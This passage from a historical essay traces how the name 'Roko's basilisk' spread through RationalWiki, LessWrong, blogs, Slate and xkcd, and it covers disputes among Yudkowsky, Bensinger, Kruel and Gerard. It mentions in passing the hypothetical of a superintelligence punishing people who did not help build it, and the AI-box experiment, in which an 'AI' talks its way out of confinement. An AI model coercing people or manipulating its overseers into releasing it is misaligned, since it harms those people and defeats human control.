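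Critics of RationalWiki doubt that its editors were mainly trying to help. They have some reason to, because the editors plainly enjoyed themselves in the rest of the article. The editors tell readers that much of it will make more sense with "God" in place of "artificial intelligence". But the advice is detailed and would be odd to write purely as mockery. The editors could have wanted both to comfort LessWrong's anxious readers and to laugh at the site.

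### Kruel's essay and the Reddit forum

Kruel's interest in AI risk went well beyond Roko's argument. *‘x-risk’ directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, includes a series of interviews on the subject that he began in 2011. His main contribution to the name was his essay "How to defeat Roko's basilisk and stop worrying". RationalWiki's editors cite it when they tell anxious readers that others have worked through the same fear and calmed down.

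The title contains the full name, so everyone who followed the link saw it again. The editors' footnote also identifies Kruel as "User:Xixidu", the form wikis use for registered editors, which suggests that he had an account on RationalWiki. The footnote doesn't date the essay. It may have contributed to the first rise in searches if Kruel published it before late 2012, but otherwise he was using a name that people already knew.

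Kruel, under the username XiXiDu, also moderated a Reddit forum where someone new asked about Roko's basilisk roughly once a week, according to *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama*, a LessWrong discussion from 2022. This was probably the forum called "rokosbasilisk", which existed by August 2015, the date of a thread there that Beth Singler cites in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* A forum with that title keeps the name in use, but people had to know the name to find it.

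### How the name spread from 2012 to 2014

Journalists had started to write about LessWrong's silence before the name became a popular search. RationalWiki's editors cite Nitasha Tiku's *BetaBeat* article of 25 July 2012 as an example of journalists using the basilisk to fill space in stories about the site. By their account, LessWrong's users were still reluctant to discuss it aloud. The attention was an instance of the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something makes more people curious about it.

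Yudkowsky proposed an alternative name, "the Babyfucker", in the Reddit thread he opened around the beginning of 2013. RationalWiki's editors called it "emotionally-charged terminology". They were hostile to Yudkowsky, but the description is fair. Readers couldn't tell from the name that the idea involved AI, punishment or the danger of knowing something, and newspapers would probably not print it. Yudkowsky had also banned the topic on the site where he had most influence, which left him few people to spread a replacement. Anyone who used it would have had to explain that they meant Roko's basilisk.

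He soon used the usual name himself. In his long Reddit explanation of 2014 he asked, "What's the truth about Roko's Basilisk?" That November he joked on LessWrong that future superintelligences would condemn people who talk about Roko's Basilisk to an eternity of forum posts about it, and in the same comment he shortened the name to "RB".

The science fiction writer Charles Stross published a blog post called "Roko's Basilisk wants YOU" on 23 February 2013. He had evidently already brought up the subject on Twitter, because a reader complained to him the day before that he had just made everyone lose The Game, a joke contest that people lose by thinking about it. In the post, Stross argued that if an AI reached superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself, people alive today would have only a remote part in its creation. Punishing them for its late arrival, he argued, would be like punishing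 Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do. RationalWiki's editors added this argument to their advice for worried readers and cited Stross.

David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" appeared in *Slate* on 17 July 2014. Auerbach used the name throughout the text, though it isn't in the headline. He wrote that Roko's Basilisk worried him less than "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality". RationalWiki's editors quote this line, so by then the wiki was taking material from the press.

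It is harder to show that Stross and Auerbach took the name from RationalWiki. LessWrong's wiki editors, who had no reason to favor their critics at RationalWiki, say that site remained the main source on the affair for several years. A writer looking into it in 2013 or 2014 would very likely have read RationalWiki's account. But Stross and Auerbach could also have found the name in old LessWrong comments or in the many conversations elsewhere that used it by then.

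A LessWrong thread on 21 November 2014 discussed Randall Munroe's *xkcd* comic 1450, which is about the AI-box experiment. In the experiment, one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out of a sealed computer. Munroe mentioned Roko's basilisk only in the comic's hover text. He did not mention RationalWiki, as a moderator of Reddit's *xkcd* forum pointed out when Yudkowsky brought the wiki up there.

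The comic still led people to RationalWiki, because Munroe gave the name without explaining it and curious readers had to look it up. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one user noted that RationalWiki's article was "pretty solidly on top of google search". Another searched for "lesswrong roko basilisk" and found RationalWiki first, with nothing from Yudkowsky or LessWrong's community on the first page. This user wanted a plain explanation on LessWrong's wiki but didn't write one for fear that other users would delete it. LessWrong got such a page eleven months later.

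In the same thread, users proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. One of them wrote that the basilisk was their "involuntary mascot", so they might as well reclaim it. Others preferred a paperclip. These users did not like the publicity, but they had clearly accepted the name.

RationalWiki remained a leading source long after other accounts became available. In *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (Freethought Blogs, 2020), a blogger from outside LessWrong called it "the definitive source on the subject" and admitted that RationalWiki already covered most of what the post said.

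### What Yudkowsky and Bensinger objected to

Yudkowsky's quarrel with RationalWiki was already bitter when the comic appeared. In August 2014, according to tracingwoodgrains, he complained that the site "hates hates hates LessWrong". When Gerard came to argue with him, Yudkowsky accused him of a pattern of malicious lying and asked people not to take Gerard's word for anything.

In November, Yudkowsky set out specific charges in a Reddit comment to *xkcd*'s readers. A moderator removed it as antagonistic, then restored an edited version. Yudkowsky first rejected as false a claim by RationalWiki's editors that, under his timeless decision theory, punishing a copy of someone counts as punishing that person. He said the theory takes no position on whether a copy of a person is that person, and called the claim "either malicious or willfully ignorant".

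Kruel replied to the accusations one by one on LessWrong. He thought it "a huge exaggeration" to call the first statement malicious, and he defended RationalWiki by quoting LessWrong's own wiki entry on the theory. A user called Document saw no connection between that quotation and the disputed sentence, except that both involved simulations. Document also objected that Kruel had cut off a quotation from Roko just before words that changed its meaning. Kyre, who had at first taken Roko's words for Yudkowsky's, agreed that the quoting was selective. TobyBartels thought RationalWiki's editors were wrong about whether Roko had been advocating the reasoning he described, but that they might honestly have believed what they wrote.

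Yudkowsky was right about decision theory, since a theory about how to choose doesn't settle who counts as the same person. But he had also argued that people should regard copies of themselves as themselves. A threat to punish a copy depends on both that view and a decision theory, so an outsider could easily confuse the two without any malice. By March 2021, RationalWiki's editors were explaining them under separate headings.

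Some LessWrong users thought Yudkowsky had no right to complain. V_V argued that Yudkowsky had forbidden discussion for years and could hardly object if people learned about the idea from RationalWiki instead. Jiro added that a ban removes good information and so makes bad information more visible. ThisSpaceAvailable replied that someone who helped cause a problem still has the right to complain when others make it worse.

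Rob Bensinger made a more careful case in October 2015. At the time, RationalWiki's editors described the basilisk as "an argument used" to win people over to certain beliefs about AI, or even to get donations, but they named nobody who had used it that way. Bensinger thought that other sites had repeated this, and gave examples from *Outer Places* and *Business Insider*. He called the process "citogenesis", in which writers copy an unsupported claim from a wiki and their articles then seem to confirm it. His examples show that the other sites made similar claims but not where they got them, and he presented the sequence as his own reconstruction.

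Bensinger explained the mistake as confusing a warning with a demand for money. Roko had argued that *if* someone built a certain kind of AI, it would punish people who had not helped. A person can accept this and conclude that nobody should build the AI. Readers who made the mistake thought Roko had said that the AI was coming and that they should therefore pay. Bensinger thought this was a serious accusation to make by accident, because extorting money with a bad philosophical argument is much worse than owning a blog where someone else posted one.

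Bensinger also put "a big part of the blame" on LessWrong's moderation, because its users had had little chance to say what they believed and people elsewhere had pieced the story together from rumours and fragments of old threads. RationalWiki's editors later changed at least some of what he criticised. In the 2021 copy they say that the basilisk "resembles a futurist version of Pascal's wager", the argument that people should believe in God in case he exists. They no longer say that anyone used it to raise money, but they still say that some people, mainly on LessWrong, take it quite seriously.

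### Have people confused the name with the description?

Yudkowsky and Bensinger objected to RationalWiki's account of what Roko had argued and who had believed him. Their objections don't show that RationalWiki invented the name, because its editors could have misunderstood the argument whether they coined the name or found it on LessWrong.

Most readers learned the name and the description from the same RationalWiki page. Bensinger wrote of "RationalWiki's version of Roko's basilisk", meaning its account of the argument. A LessWrong user in the 2022 discussion wrote that RationalWiki's article "made the whole thing popular". Someone who heard complaints like these secondhand could easily conclude that RationalWiki had made up Roko's basilisk, and then that it had made up the name too. This is only a guess at how the belief arose, since nobody is on record as reasoning this way, but it would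 explain why the belief has no obvious author.

The 2022 comment also shows how the story grew. Its writer was right that RationalWiki ranked highly on Google, where journalists looking up LessWrong would find it. But the writer also claimed that RationalWiki's editors had decided that a post on LessWrong must represent what all its users think. The anonymous editor did write in 2010 that "they really do believe that", but by 2021 RationalWiki's editors attributed the belief only to "some people".

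### David Gerard's part

Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* calls Gerard the "primary author" of RationalWiki's article on the basilisk. Its writer had recorded a podcast with Gerard, so was in a good position to know. Tracingwoodgrains agrees, reporting that Gerard returned to the article hundreds of times.

tracingwoodgrains asks readers to treat the account as that of "a close onlooker" with strong opinions, and tells it as the story of a man taking revenge on a community he once liked. Its dates and quotations are more useful here than its guesses about his motives. One of the dates bears on an old puzzle. Gerard began posting on LessWrong in October 2010, almost three months after Roko's post, so the commenter called Gerard who warned Roko about a mob with pitchforks was probably someone else.

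Soon after the affair, Gerard called it "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong" and predicted that it would be in every history of the site. tracingwoodgrains thinks that the basilisk was a passing curiosity for most users, and that Gerard set out to make the prediction come true. Gerard did work at it, but the prediction was reasonable, because historians were likely to write about a founder who shouted at a respected contributor in capital letters and then banned the subject for five years.

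Gerard was also an administrator of Wikipedia, which is independent of RationalWiki. The 2022 commenter says that Wikipedia mentions the basilisk because of him, but the history by tracingwoodgrains, a critic of Gerard, contradicts this. Another administrator, Sandstein, added a section on the basilisk to Wikipedia's article about LessWrong the day after Auerbach's piece came out in *Slate*. Gerard made his first small changes to it a day later. He then became the article's main editor and kept the basilisk prominent, restoring its separate section in 2015 after other editors had merged it into the account of the site's history.

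Gerard declined to answer tracingwoodgrains's questions, saying he couldn't see it as "any sort of productive use of my time", so his side has to come from what he wrote earlier. He told LessWrong's users that RationalWiki really did love them and that they should think of it as an "unpleasable fanbase". Even after losing his temper with Yudkowsky, he wrote that he liked the site, and Yudkowsky said at the time that Gerard was critical but not a troll. By early 2014 he found much of LessWrong "utterly offputting and repellent", though by then his reasons included some users' politics as well as the basilisk.
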